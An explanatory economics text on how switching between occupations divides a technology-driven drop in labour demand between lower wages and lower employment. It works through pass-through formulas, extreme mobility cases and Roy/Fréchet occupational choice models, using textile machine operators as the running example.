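# How switching between occupations absorbs or spreads the wage effects of new technology

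## What does it mean for a technology shock to reach wages?

New technologies such as industrial robots or programs that draft text usually take over only some of the tasks of some occupations. Employers then want less labour (occasionally more) from those occupations at the pay they offered before. How much wages change depends a good deal on whether workers switch occupations. If they stay, their pay adjusts to the change in demand. If demand falls and they can easily move into other work, the occupation shrinks, its pay falls less, and the people who leave compete for jobs elsewhere. Economists call the outcome incidence, meaning who bears a shock, and in what form, once wages and employment have adjusted.

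### Occupations, labour demand and labour supply

An occupation is broader than a job. The International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the tasks and duties of one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* places someone with the job title Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse in the occupation of registered nurses. The 2018 US classification has 867 occupations at its finest level and 23 groups at its coarsest. The choice of level matters because it affects which moves count as switching occupations. An animal scientist who becomes a soil scientist has switched at the finest level but not at the coarsest.

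Textile machine operators will serve as the running example. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, had ChatGPT judge 19,200 work tasks one at a time, asking whether robots, machines and ordinary software could do each of them without a person. ChatGPT judged that they could do about half of textile machine operators' tasks. That share is the occupation's exposure to automation, which measures what machines could do but not how they affect employers' demand for workers. A mill that buys the machines needs fewer operators per metre of cloth, but its costs also fall, and if cheaper cloth sells in much larger quantities, the mill may need more operators than before. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, build their model around these opposing effects of substitution and scale. The discussion below assumes that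 the substitution effect is larger, so demand for operators falls.

Labour demand is the number of operators that mills would hire at each wage. It falls as the wage rises, because mills use other kinds of worker instead, or because cloth costs more to make and they sell less of it. The demand elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which labour demand falls when operators' wage rises by one per cent relative to other wages.

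Labour supply to the occupation is the number of people who choose to be operators at each wage, given what they could earn elsewhere. The supply elasticity, θ, is the percentage rise in that number when the relative wage rises by one per cent. Here everybody works, so labour supply concerns only which occupation people choose. In most public debate, the term refers to whether people work and for how many hours.

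Suppose that 100,000 operators earn 20 dollars an hour, and that after the machines arrive the mills would keep all 100,000 only at 14 dollars. This is a demand shock of 30 per cent, measured as the change in the wage employers would pay for the same number of workers. The actual wage need not fall by the full 30 per cent, because the number of operators will change: at 14 dollars, many would do better in another occupation.

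### Lower pay, fewer workers, more competition elsewhere

The shock can appear as lower pay for the operators who stay, as fewer operators, or as lower pay in the occupations that former operators enter, where employers now have more applicants to choose from. These outcomes depend on one another. Each operator who leaves makes the remaining ones scarcer, so the mills must pay them more than if all 100,000 had stayed, but those who leave compete with other workers for jobs. In Carpena and Galle's model, departures both dampen the shock for the stayers and cause ripple effects on wages in other occupations. A small fall in operators' pay is therefore poor evidence that the machines did little, because most of the occupation could disappear with its wage hardly changed if the operators had good jobs to move to.

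Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared young women's work across US cities that mechanised their telephone exchanges at different times. Mechanisation eliminated most operator jobs, but employment among later cohorts of young women did not fall, because growth in middle-skill clerical jobs and lower-skill service jobs made up for the loss. Women who already worked as operators did worse. They find that a decade later these women were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. A series of operators' wages would not show these outcomes, because it covers only the women who still had the job. The simple model below also does not include leaving work altogether. Pay can also change without headcount. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, an early study from an investment firm, report slower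 real wage growth in AI-exposed occupations and no detectable change in employment.

### The division in one market

A little algebra gives the size of each effect. Write w for the operators' wage relative to other wages, meaning the pay for a fixed amount of work, and L for the number of operators. Logarithms are convenient here because a small change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change, so that elasticities become plain coefficients. Demand is

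ln w = d − (1/σ) ln L

where d stands for everything, apart from the number of operators, that affects what mills would pay. The coefficient 1/σ comes straight from the definition of σ: if a wage one per cent higher cuts the number of operators wanted by σ per cent, then a workforce one per cent larger lowers the wage mills will pay by 1/σ per cent. Supply is

ln L = θ ln w

with a constant left out, since it has no bearing on changes. The new technology shifts d. Writing Δ for a change and putting the supply equation into the demand equation gives

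Δ ln w = Δd − (θ/σ) Δ ln w

The wage appears on both sides because a lower wage drives operators out, and their departure pushes the wage back up. Collecting the wage terms on the left gives (1 + θ/σ) Δ ln w = Δd, and therefore

Δ ln w = [σ/(σ + θ)] Δd

Δ ln L = [θσ/(σ + θ)] Δd

The pass-through, σ/(σ + θ), is the share of the demand shock that reaches the occupation's relative wage. Employment absorbs the rest, θ/(σ + θ).

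Fan takes σ = 1.34 from earlier work by Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, and estimates θ = 3.12 from US employment changes during past automation, using the simplest version of the model. The pass-through is then 1.34/4.46, or 0.30. A shock of 30 per cent lowers the operators' relative wage by about 9 per cent, and their number falls 3.12 times as much, by about 28 per cent. If other wages do not change, the number of operators falls from 100,000 to roughly 72,000, and their wage falls from 20 dollars to 18.20.

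One can check this from the mills' demand for operators. At the old wage, mills would want about 40 per cent fewer operators, since 1.34 × 30 is 40. The 9 per cent fall in the wage reverses about 12 points of that drop, which leaves 28. One can also start from the fall in employment. Losing 28 per cent of the operators raises what mills would pay for each remaining one by 28/1.34, or 21 per cent, so the wage falls by 30 less 21, or 9 per cent. Employment "absorbs" 70 per cent of the shock in the sense that its fall offsets 21 of the 30 points. Employment itself falls by 28 per cent, not by 70 per cent or by 70 per cent of 30.

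The figures are linear approximations. If the shock is a drop from 20 dollars to 14 and both elasticities stay constant, wages fall by 10.2 per cent and employment by 28.4 per cent, so the approximation error is small. We cannot tell from the algebra whether the elasticities would stay constant through so large a change.

A larger θ lowers the pass-through, as one would expect. A larger σ raises it, which is less obvious. When mills can readily substitute other labour for operators, losing some operators hardly makes the rest more valuable, so departures do little to restore their pay. But this result depends on measuring the shock by the wage. If the shock is instead that mills want 40 per cent fewer operators at the old wage, the wage falls by 40/(σ + θ) per cent. That is again 9 per cent with these numbers, but now a higher σ makes the fall smaller. Fan writes the shock in this form, as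 a change in the number of workers wanted, and divides it by σ before applying the pass-through. Anyone comparing estimates across papers has to know which measure each paper uses.

### The same fraction in the theory of taxes

Public-finance economists used this formula to study who really pays a tax before it was applied to technology. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) begin their survey, *Tax Incidence*, by observing that the person who legally owes a tax may not be the person it makes poorer. For instance, American employers and employees each owe half of the payroll tax, but the standard view among economists is that employees bear all of it.

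In Fullerton and Metcalf's simplest model, the employer pays a tax on wages. The tax lowers the wage an employer will pay for any given number of workers, just as the machines lower the wage the mills will pay. Setting the change in labour demand equal to the change in labour supply, they find that workers' take-home wage falls by a fraction of the tax equal to the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities (ignoring minus signs), or σ/(σ + θ) in the present notation. They note that the principle holds for a tax in any competitive market, and a tax on goods is divided between buyers and sellers. McGraw Hill's *Elasticity and tax incidence*, a textbook supplement, derives the sellers' share as the demand elasticity over the sum of the two elasticities, and the buyers' share as the supply elasticity over the same sum. Workers correspond to the sellers because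 they sell labour.

EconPort's *Elasticity and the Incidence of a Tax*, a university teaching handbook, explains that buyers or sellers with poor alternatives to the taxed market usually bear the larger part of the tax. By the same intuition, an operator with poor alternatives in other occupations should bear more of a technology shock.

The parallel with a wage tax is limited. Employers pay whatever part of a wage tax workers escape, as a higher cost of labour. A machine creates no tax to divide, and the 21 points that do not reach the operators' wage come from the rise in an operator's value once operators are scarce. The formula also does not cover the 28,000 people who left, who now earn whatever their next occupation pays. It takes wages in other occupations as given, which is reasonable if the leavers are few and scatter widely. Spread over a workforce of ten million, they add 0.3 per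 cent to it, enough to lower pay there by about 0.2 per cent at the same σ. The assumption would be a bad one if they all moved into one occupation the size of their old one.

### Relative and absolute wages

Everything so far concerns the operators' wage relative to other wages. That relative wage can fall by 9 per cent even as the amount operators can buy rises, because a technology that displaces some workers may also raise total output, and higher output raises the demand for labour generally. In Fan's model, the change in each occupation's wage has two parts. The first comes from total output and is the same percentage for every occupation. The second comes from demand shocks to particular occupations, and the pass-through applies only to this part. An equal percentage rise in all wages gives nobody a reason to switch occupations, so switching does not reduce it.

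Suppose, for illustration, that the growth in output lifts all wages by 12 per cent. Operators then gain about 3 per cent, while people in unaffected occupations gain 12. The gap between them widens by the same 9 per cent as before. Without the growth in output, the gap would be the same, but operators' wages would fall by 9 per cent.

In Carpena and Galle's simulation of the spread of large language models, real wages rise in every occupation. They rise least for scientific technicians and workers in administrative services, whose work is both highly exposed and fairly easy to replace. These results depend on the elasticities assumed. In other runs of the same model, where machines substitute closely enough for people, real wages stagnate or fall for some groups of workers, and limited mobility between occupations makes the falls larger. So a technology shock can raise or lower real wages,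 depending on the case. For the operators, with a pass-through of 0.30 and a shock of 30 per cent, real wages rise only if the gain common to all occupations is more than 9 per cent.

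## What happens with no mobility, perfect mobility or perfectly elastic demand?

The pass-through for textile machine operators is 0.30, but economists often build models in which pass-through is exactly zero or one, usually because the mathematics is easier. These extreme cases show the effect of each elasticity separately, and many general claims about technology and wages come from models that assume one of them.

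### Operators who cannot leave

If operators have no other occupation open to them (θ is zero), all 100,000 stay whatever the pay. The mills will keep that many only at 14 dollars, so the wage falls from 20 dollars to 14, by the full 30 per cent of the shock. At 17 dollars the mills would want fewer than 100,000 operators, and those without jobs would offer to work for less. The size of σ makes no difference, because σ matters only when the number of operators changes. Since employment stays at 100,000, employment figures alone would show no effect from the machines.

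### Operators who leave at the slightest loss

Suppose that θ is extremely large. In Fan's model this happens when people no longer differ in which occupations they are good at, so a tiny difference in pay makes them switch. A mill that offers 19 dollars while comparable work elsewhere still pays 20 loses its operators. The mills therefore have to keep paying 20 dollars, and at that wage they want about 40 per cent fewer operators. Employment falls to roughly 60,000, the relative wage does not change, and pass-through is zero.

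Wages can differ between occupations even under perfect mobility. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, note that occupations with longer training or more unpleasant work must still pay more to attract workers. The ratios between wages stay fixed, so all wages rise or fall together.

Caselli and Manning prove that they must rise, provided that doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive and the interest rate stays constant. With one good and one kind of labour the proof is short. Let w be the real wage, L the number of workers in the whole economy, Y total output, X the materials that firms use up, K the stock of capital, and c the yearly cost of a unit of capital (interest plus depreciation). Labour receives whatever the other inputs do not:

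wL = Y − X − cK

A better technology raises output by some amount G even if nobody changes the inputs. Firms will in fact buy more or less capital and materials, but they were already using each up to the point where one more unit just paid for itself, so small adjustments add as much to cost as to output. That leaves

L Δw = G − K Δc

If the cost of capital, c, is constant, the right-hand side is G and the wage must rise. If c rises, the wage may not. Suppose output after materials is 100, of which labour gets 65 and capital 35, and the technology adds 2. If the cost of capital stays constant, wages rise by about 3 per cent. If it rises by 10 per cent, capital's owners take another 3.5, and wages fall by about 2 per cent for everybody, however easily people switch occupations.

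Caselli and Manning treat this as a hypothetical case, since they see no clear reason for technology to raise the interest rate. Other economists take it more seriously. Commenting on *an old result on automation and wages* (2019), a Digitopoly blog post about their article, Ben Moll described a project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo that overturns the result by making the supply of capital less than perfectly elastic. According to slides on the same article in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, if wages fall for this reason, the problem is that too little investment follows the new technology.

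Caselli and Manning list other ways in which the common wage change could be a fall. Robots might need a scarce material, such as a rare earth, whose owners would then collect the gains. Firms might gain market power and raise their mark-ups. Or robots might become identical to people, so that labour is no longer scarce. In the last case wages and prices both fall to zero, a state they call total abundance. They concede that their method, which compares economies that have finished adjusting, cannot describe how an economy would reach that state.

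How easily machines can replace workers can also matter well short of that point. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI raises the wage if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below about 3.03 and lowers it if the elasticity is higher, before the rest of the economy adjusts. Mobility between occupations protects workers from a wage loss limited to some occupations, but not from a general fall in wages.

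### Employers who can replace the work exactly

The remaining extreme is perfectly elastic demand, where σ is infinite. Suppose a machine can do exactly what an operator does, hour for hour, and its running cost drops from 20 dollars an hour to 14. No mill will now pay an operator more than 14 dollars an hour, and at that wage it is equally willing to hire any number. The wage depends only on what the work is worth to employers, however many people offer to do it.

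The operators' wage therefore falls by the full 30 per cent, as it did when they could not leave. With a constant θ of 3.12, about two thirds of them now leave, and they may do better elsewhere. (The linear formula gives 94 per cent, so the approximation that worked well earlier fails here.) When σ was 1.34, departures made the remaining operators more valuable and offset 21 of the 30 percentage points of the wage loss. Here departures do not raise the pay of those who stay, because a mill that loses an operator starts up another machine at the same cost.

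Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, state this limit in a footnote to their model of the German labour market. When σ is infinite, wages move by the full amount of a demand shock, and a change in the supply of workers affects only employment. For example, if more people want to be operators, the mills hire them all at 14 dollars.

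Pass-through is zero if only θ is infinite and one if only σ is infinite. When both are finite, however large, it depends only on their ratio, because σ/(σ + θ) equals 1/(1 + θ/σ). If the two elasticities are equal, half of the shock reaches the wage, whether both are 2 or both are 2,000. How much mobility dampens the wage effect therefore depends on how easily employers can do without the workers who leave.

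### The same shock in wages and in workers

The shock can also be measured by the fall in the number of operators employers want at the old wage. The wage then falls by 40/(σ + θ) per cent. As σ grows and demand approaches perfect elasticity, this fall goes to zero, even though pass-through goes to one.

Both statements are correct, and they describe different experiments. The table keeps θ at 3.12 and varies σ. At every value of σ, the mills would pay 30 per cent less for the same workforce in the third column, and would employ 40 per cent fewer operators at the same wage in the fourth.

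| σ | Pass-through | Fall in wage if mills would pay 30% less | Fall in wage if mills want 40% fewer operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 1.34 | 0.30 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 18.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 29.1% | 0.4% |

The columns agree at a σ of 1.34 because both then describe the same shock. A 30 per cent fall in the value of the work reduces the number of operators wanted by 30 times 1.34, or about 40 per cent. The columns differ widely at a σ of 100, where employers are so sensitive to wages that they would take back all the unwanted operators for a wage cut of 0.4 per cent. A 40 per cent drop in the number wanted therefore means that the work has lost only 0.4 per cent of its value, and nearly all of that loss reaches the wage.

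The underlying shock in Fan's equations is a change in the share of an occupation's tasks that people perform. Fan's statement that shocks reach wages completely as σ becomes infinite refers to this shock after it has been converted into a change in the wage offered. Böhm and colleagues instead change the weight of each occupation in production, which alters the wage offered directly.

Which of the two measures is right depends on the purpose. An engineer's report that machines have taken over a given share of operators' tasks describes something close to a number of workers, while the cost of a machine that does the job for 14 dollars an hour can be read as a wage.

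### When better machines lower demand, and when they raise it

So far we have assumed that demand for operators falls. Carpena and Galle work out when it does. In their model, each occupation combines labour and machines to make a product (cloth, in the operators' case), and buyers divide their spending among the products of all occupations. The elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, η (σ in Carpena and Galle), measures how readily a mill replaces one with the other when their relative cost changes. The final-demand elasticity, ψ, is the percentage by which purchases of cloth rise when its relative price falls by one per cent. The reallocation elasticity, κ, measures the same response of headcount to pay as θ.

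Let P be the cost of a metre of cloth, with all changes relative to some other occupation. Operators' pay as a share of total spending equals labour's share of the cost of cloth multiplied by cloth's share of spending. In logarithms, labour's share of cost changes by (1 − η)(Δ ln w − Δ ln P), and cloth's share of spending by (1 − ψ) Δ ln P. Together they make

(1 − η) Δ ln w + (η − ψ) Δ ln P

On the supply side, the share of all earnings that goes to operators changes by κ Δ ln w. Setting the two equal and collecting the wage terms gives Carpena and Galle's first proposition:

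Δ ln w = [(η − ψ)/(η + κ − 1)] Δ ln P

They derive it for a single group of workers with the same η and κ in every occupation, and it holds for large changes as well as small ones.

Their illustration uses an η of 1.95, a ψ of 1.34 and a κ of 2.9. The fraction is then 0.61/3.85, or 0.16, so if the relative cost of cloth falls by 10 per cent, operators' relative wage falls by about 1.6 per cent. No mobility corresponds to a κ close to 1, not zero, because in this model people who join an occupation are less productive there than those already in it. That raises the fraction to 0.61/1.95, or 0.31, and the wage fall to 3.1 per cent. As κ grows without limit, the fraction goes to zero, just as pass-through did when θ became infinite.

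Carpena and Galle point out a weakness in the proposition: it connects two outcomes, since the cost of cloth includes the operators' wage. They address this in their second proposition, where they prove that when an occupation's machines become more productive relative to those of other occupations, the relative cost of its product always falls. The direction of the wage change then depends only on whether η or ψ is larger.

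If labour makes up 76 per cent of costs, the share Carpena and Galle use, a 10 per cent improvement in the mills' machines would by itself cut the cost of cloth by about 2.4 per cent. The wage also falls by about 0.4 per cent relative to other occupations, which brings the total cost reduction to 2.7 per cent. With no mobility, the relative wage would fall by 1.0 per cent. These changes are small for a 10 per cent improvement, partly because machines account for only a quarter of costs and partly because the substitution and scale effects nearly cancel.

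They cancel when η equals ψ. Mills then need as many operators as before, and nobody has a reason to move. All wages still buy more, because cloth is cheaper. If ψ is larger than η, mills need more operators and operators' relative wage rises. With a ψ of 2.5 and the other values unchanged, the 10 per cent fall in cost would raise that wage by about 1.4 per cent. This can happen even while labour's share of the cost of cloth shrinks, so a falling labour share in an occupation does not prove that its workers are losing.

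Mobility does not affect whether an occupation's wages rise or fall. It appears only in the denominator of the wage formula, so greater mobility shrinks both gains and losses. When demand for an occupation rises, newcomers limit the pay increase for those already there.

The result is therefore only as reliable as the estimates of η and ψ. The value of 1.34 for ψ comes from Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, the same source that Fan uses for σ. In principle ψ and σ differ, since ψ refers to the product and σ to the labour that goes into it. With these values and labour at 76 per cent of costs, the elasticity of demand for labour would be about 1.49, a weighted average of ψ and η. The value of 2.9 for κ is Carpena and Galle's own estimate for workers over 46.

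The evidence for the η of 1.95 is weaker. With no direct estimate for the use of large language models, they assign values to nine broad occupations and take the average. They set a range from 0.9 to 3, based on studies of earlier equipment and early evidence on language models, and place each occupation within it according to how often users of Anthropic's model Claude hand over a task instead of working through it with the model. Because the range includes 1.34, their choice of values is largely why demand falls in some occupations and rises in others.

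### Models that begin at an extreme

Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, present what they call the canonical model, with two kinds of worker, high-skilled (H) and low-skilled (L). Each group supplies a fixed amount of labour and nobody changes group. If A<sub>H</sub> and A<sub>L</sub> stand for the productivity that technology gives each group, the wage gap is

ln(w<sub>H</sub>/w<sub>L</sub>) = [(σ − 1)/σ] ln(A<sub>H</sub>/A<sub>L</sub>) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

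With H and L fixed, any change in the technology term affects only wages. The equation suits questions about decades of rising education and rising demand for graduates, because schooling data can provide the number of workers in each group. It cannot show how much switching between occupations would reduce a shock's effect on wages.

The same chapter contains a richer model, in which workers with low, medium and high skills divide up a range of tasks. Böhm and colleagues class the supply of labour to tasks in this model as perfectly elastic, but the basic version combines perfect mobility within skill groups with no mobility between them. People move freely between tasks within their group and earn the same wage in all of them. When machines take over some medium-skill tasks, the wage of every medium-skilled worker falls relative to both other groups. If textile operators and lorry drivers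 both belong to the medium group, a loom that replaces operators lowers drivers' pay by as much as operators' pay. The model can therefore explain why wages in the middle of the distribution fell relative to those at the top and bottom, but not why operators' wages would fall relative to drivers'.

With no mobility, so that each kind of labour is in fixed supply, Caselli and Manning prove that a better technology must raise the real wage of at least one kind. They also prove that the average real wage rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In an example they construct where the average falls, one kind of worker makes consumer goods and another makes investment goods, and a technology that makes capital much more useful in the consumer sector raises the price of investment goods. With perfect mobility, every worker gains. In the published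 version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they write more cautiously that new technology is "unlikely to cause wages for all workers to fall".

These results hold for almost any technology that lowers costs, whichever tasks it takes over, but they don't give magnitudes or cover the cases between the extremes. This limits their use for analyzing redistribution. Caselli and Manning observe that if workers can't switch occupations, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers without changing what anyone produces. With perfect mobility, nobody falls behind, so nobody needs compensation. Between these extremes, taxing the occupations that gain would discourage people from moving into them, but the results don't show by how much.

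Trade economists use the same pair of assumptions. Rodriguez-Clare (2019) writes in *Slicing the Pie*, a set of lecture slides, that standard multi-sector trade models let workers move freely between sectors, while "specific factors" models keep them where they are. Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi include both as limits of a model with a κ like the one above. Carpena and Galle similarly describe their model as covering the range between Caselli and Manning's two cases.

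Caselli and Manning defend perfect mobility as "not a bad approximation to the data" because employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time and relative wages only modestly. This pattern is evidence of a high θ, since θ is the ratio of the employment change to the wage change after a demand shock. But relative wages have still changed, and at Fan's estimate of θ, nearly a third of the shock reaches the operators' wage. With a σ of 1.34, θ would have to be above 25, about eight times Fan's figure, for pass-through to fall below 5 per cent.

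## Where does an occupation's supply elasticity come from?

So far we have taken the supply elasticity θ as given, such as 3.12 for the textile machine operators. Economists derive it from a model of how people choose occupations. The same model predicts where people who leave an occupation go and how productive they are there.

### Hunters and fishers

In his 1951 article *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings*, the economist A. D. Roy imagined a village where people either hunt rabbits or catch trout. Each villager has some skill at both and chooses whichever pays them better. The choice depends on comparative advantage, so a villager who is excellent at both may make the same choice as one who is poor at both. If the price of trout falls, only the fishers who could have earned almost as much from rabbits switch. Models built on this idea are called Roy models.

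Roy assumed that the logarithms of people's skills follow a normal distribution. Honore and Heckman (1990) show in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* that, under this assumption, earnings are less unequal when people choose their occupations than when they are assigned to them at random. With hundreds of occupations, the normal distribution gives no simple formula for how many people choose each one. Modern versions of Roy's model mostly use the Fréchet distribution, which gives such a formula. Böhm and colleagues trace this approach to a 2002 model of international trade by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum.

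### From differences between people to θ

Let ε<sub>o</sub> be a worker's productivity in occupation o, and let w<sub>o</sub> be the skill price there, meaning the pay for a fixed amount of effective work. The worker would earn w<sub>o</sub>ε<sub>o</sub> in that occupation and picks the one where this is highest. Under a Fréchet distribution, the chance that a worker's productivity is no higher than z is

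Pr(ε<sub>o</sub> ≤ z) = exp(−A<sub>o</sub> z<sup>−θ</sup>)

In any given occupation, most people are middling and a few are very good. A<sub>o</sub> determines the general level of productivity in the occupation, and θ determines how much people's productivity differs. A higher θ means that people are more alike. We assume for now that a worker's productivity in one occupation is independent of their productivity in any other.

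Earnings in occupation o are below z when ε<sub>o</sub> is below z/w<sub>o</sub>. This has probability exp(−x<sub>o</sub> z<sup>−θ</sup>), where x<sub>o</sub> = A<sub>o</sub>w<sub>o</sub><sup>θ</sup>. Differentiating gives the probability density of earning exactly z there:

θ x<sub>o</sub> z<sup>−θ−1</sup> exp(−x<sub>o</sub> z<sup>−θ</sup>)

The worker chooses o if every other occupation would pay less than z. Because the draws are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, exp[−(X − x<sub>o</sub>) z<sup>−θ</sup>], where X is the sum of x over all occupations. Multiplying the two expressions gives

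(x<sub>o</sub>/X) × θ X z<sup>−θ−1</sup> exp(−X z<sup>−θ</sup>)

Everything after the multiplication sign is the density of a worker's best available earnings, which adds up to one over all values of z. The share of workers who choose occupation o is therefore

π<sub>o</sub> = x<sub>o</sub>/X = A<sub>o</sub>w<sub>o</sub><sup>θ</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> A<sub>k</sub>w<sub>k</sub><sup>θ</sup>

Comparing two occupations and taking logarithms gives

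ln(π<sub>o</sub>/π<sub>k</sub>) = θ ln(w<sub>o</sub>/w<sub>k</sub>) + ln(A<sub>o</sub>/A<sub>k</sub>)

This is the supply curve used in the one-market calculation. The parameter that describes how much people differ is also the supply elasticity.

Suppose there are only two occupations, operating textile machines and packing boxes, with 100,000 workers in each and equal skill prices. The skill price for operators then falls by 10 per cent. An operator who earned 20 dollars an hour would now earn 18, so they leave if they could earn 19 as a packer and stay if they could earn only 14. The number who leave depends on how many operators are nearly as good at packing, which depends on θ.

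| θ | How much more the median operator earned than he or she would have as a packer | Operators who leave after a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 171% | 5.8% |
| 3.12 | 42% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 12% | 48.3% |

When workers differ little in how well suited they are to different occupations, most have only a small advantage in their own, so a modest wage cut is enough to make many of them switch.

At a θ of 3.12, the 16 per cent in the table is well below the 28 per cent of operators who left after a 9 per cent cut in the earlier example. The difference comes from the size of the occupation. If only w<sub>o</sub> changes, the elasticity of employment in o is θ(1 − π<sub>o</sub>), which is 1.56 when operators are half the workforce. In an economy with hundreds of occupations, π<sub>o</sub> is tiny and the elasticity is close to θ. Workers with that many alternatives are more likely to have one nearly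 as good as the mill.

The ε terms can also describe tastes. In Fan's main version, every operator produces and earns the same amount, but those with a high ε find the work less of an effort. People make the same choices as before, so the formula for employment shares does not change. The interpretation matters only for calculating how much work the movers do.

### Where the leavers go

Independent draws imply, implausibly, that workers who leave an occupation spread across all the others in proportion to their size. In the formula for employment shares, the ratio of employment in any two occupations depends only on the wages and productivities in those two, so when textile operators' pay falls, all other occupations grow by the same percentage. If a country has ten times as many nurses as shoe machine operators, ten textile operators become nurses for every one who moves to shoe machines.

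This happens because, with independent draws, a person's skill at running a loom is unrelated to their skill at anything else. In reality, someone who runs one machine well can probably run another.

To allow for this, Fan lets productivities be correlated across occupations. The probability that all of a worker's productivities are below given levels becomes

Pr(ε<sub>1</sub> ≤ z<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub> ≤ z<sub>2</sub>, …) = exp[−F(A<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub><sup>−θ</sup>, A<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub><sup>−θ</sup>, …)]

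The function F describes the correlation. If F simply adds up its arguments, the draws are independent and we are back to the previous model. Fan illustrates the alternative with four occupations in two pairs, for which

F = (x<sub>1</sub><sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup>)<sup>1−ρ</sup> + (x<sub>3</sub><sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup> + x<sub>4</sub><sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup>)<sup>1−ρ</sup>

Here ρ lies between zero and one, and a higher ρ means that people who are good at one occupation in a pair tend to be good at the other.

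Suppose one pair of occupations is textile and shoe machine operators, the other is accountants and market researchers, and each of the four occupations employs a quarter of all workers. Then textile operators' pay falls slightly. If ρ is zero, a third of the textile operators who leave go to each of the other three occupations. If ρ is 0.5, 60 per cent become shoe machine operators and 20 per cent go to each of the two office occupations. If ρ is 0.75, the shares are 78, 11 and 11 per cent.

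With θ unchanged, correlation also makes more textile operators leave, because many of them now have a close alternative. The elasticity of their employment with respect to their own pay rises from 0.75θ when ρ is zero to 1.25θ when ρ is 0.5. With correlation, θ measures only how readily people move between the pairs. The corresponding elasticity within a pair is θ/(1 − ρ). An estimate of θ from a model with independent draws mixes the two kinds of move.

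Carpena and Galle also group occupations into routine and non-routine work. In their model, workers learn how productive they would be in each group and pick one. Only then do they learn how productive they would be in each occupation within it and pick an occupation. This gives separate elasticities for moves within and between groups. Carpena and Galle prefer this approach to a single correlated draw because it allows moves between groups to be easier than moves within them, which their data sometimes require. Fan avoids fixed groups by making the correlation between two occupations depend on the similarity of the skills they use.

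### What existing job changes reveal

In these models it makes no difference which occupation a worker is in already. Böhm and colleagues build their model around that starting point. A worker who begins in occupation i and considers occupation j weighs up

θ ln w<sub>j</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub> + a personal taste for j

The term a<sub>ij</sub> covers whatever makes the move from i to j easy or hard, such as having to learn new tasks or get a licence. The tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, which is the distribution of the logarithm of a Fréchet draw after suitable rescaling. Without the a<sub>ij</sub> terms, the model would therefore be the independent one described above. With them, the share of workers starting in i who end up in j is

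m<sub>ij</sub> = exp(θ ln w<sub>j</sub> + a<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(θ ln w<sub>k</sub> + a<sub>ik</sub>)

This is the standard logit formula. It includes those who stay, for whom i and j are the same.

Estimating a cost for each pair would be laborious, since even 120 occupations have 14,280 ordered pairs. Böhm and colleagues show that it is unnecessary. If ln w<sub>j</sub> rises slightly, m<sub>ij</sub> changes at the rate θm<sub>ij</sub>(1 − m<sub>ij</sub>), and the costs enter only through m<sub>ij</sub>, which we can observe. Employment in j is the sum of arrivals from every starting occupation (again including stayers), so we weight each of these changes by the size of the starting occupation, π<sub>i</sub>, add them up and divide by π<sub>j</sub>. The elasticity of employment in j with respect to its own wage is θd<sub>jj</sub>, where

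d<sub>jj</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> m<sub>ij</sub>(1 − m<sub>ij</sub>) / π<sub>j</sub>

The response to the wage in another occupation k, the cross-elasticity, is θd<sub>jk</sub>, where

d<sub>jk</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> m<sub>ij</sub>m<sub>ik</sub> / π<sub>j</sub>

Suppose two occupations are of equal size. If 10 per cent of the workers in each switch to the other over five years, d<sub>jj</sub> is 0.18. If only 1 per cent switch, it is 0.02. Supply is about nine times as elastic in the first case as in the second, and we can calculate this without knowing θ or any of the costs. If the starting occupation made no difference, half of each group would switch and d<sub>jj</sub> would be 0.5, which equals 1 − π<sub>o</sub> in the independent model.

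Moves made while wages are stable can predict the response to a wage change, even when equal numbers move in each direction. People who move despite a high cost must have an unusually strong taste for the new occupation. If many people have a strong enough taste to move, many others fall just short, and a small pay rise in that occupation will lead them to move too. With a θ of 3, a 10 per cent pay rise for packers increases the flow from operating to packing by about a third. This would raise the flow from 2 per cent of operators to 2.6 per cent, but from 0.1 per cent to only 0.13 per cent.

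The formula for d<sub>jk</sub> shows that two occupations can compete for workers even if nobody moves directly between them, provided both recruit from the same third occupation. Competition is also equally strong in both directions, even when more workers move one way than the other. Böhm and colleagues give the example of doctors who can become plumbers, but plumbers who can never become doctors. More doctors become plumbers if plumbers' pay rises, and fewer do if doctors' pay rises. When the two occupations are the same size, the model predicts that the flow changes by the same amount in both cases.

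In West German records of full-time male workers' moves over five-year periods between 1975 and 1984, d<sub>jj</sub> ranges from 0.07 for physicians and pharmacists to 0.80 for nursery teachers and child nurses. To convert these relative elasticities into actual ones, Böhm and colleagues need θ, which they estimate separately using the effects of changes in labour demand.

Fan writes that the differences between occupations in this model come solely from their employment shares. That is true only if workers' destinations do not depend on their starting occupation. In that case d<sub>jj</sub> would be close to one for every small occupation, which is far from the German figures.

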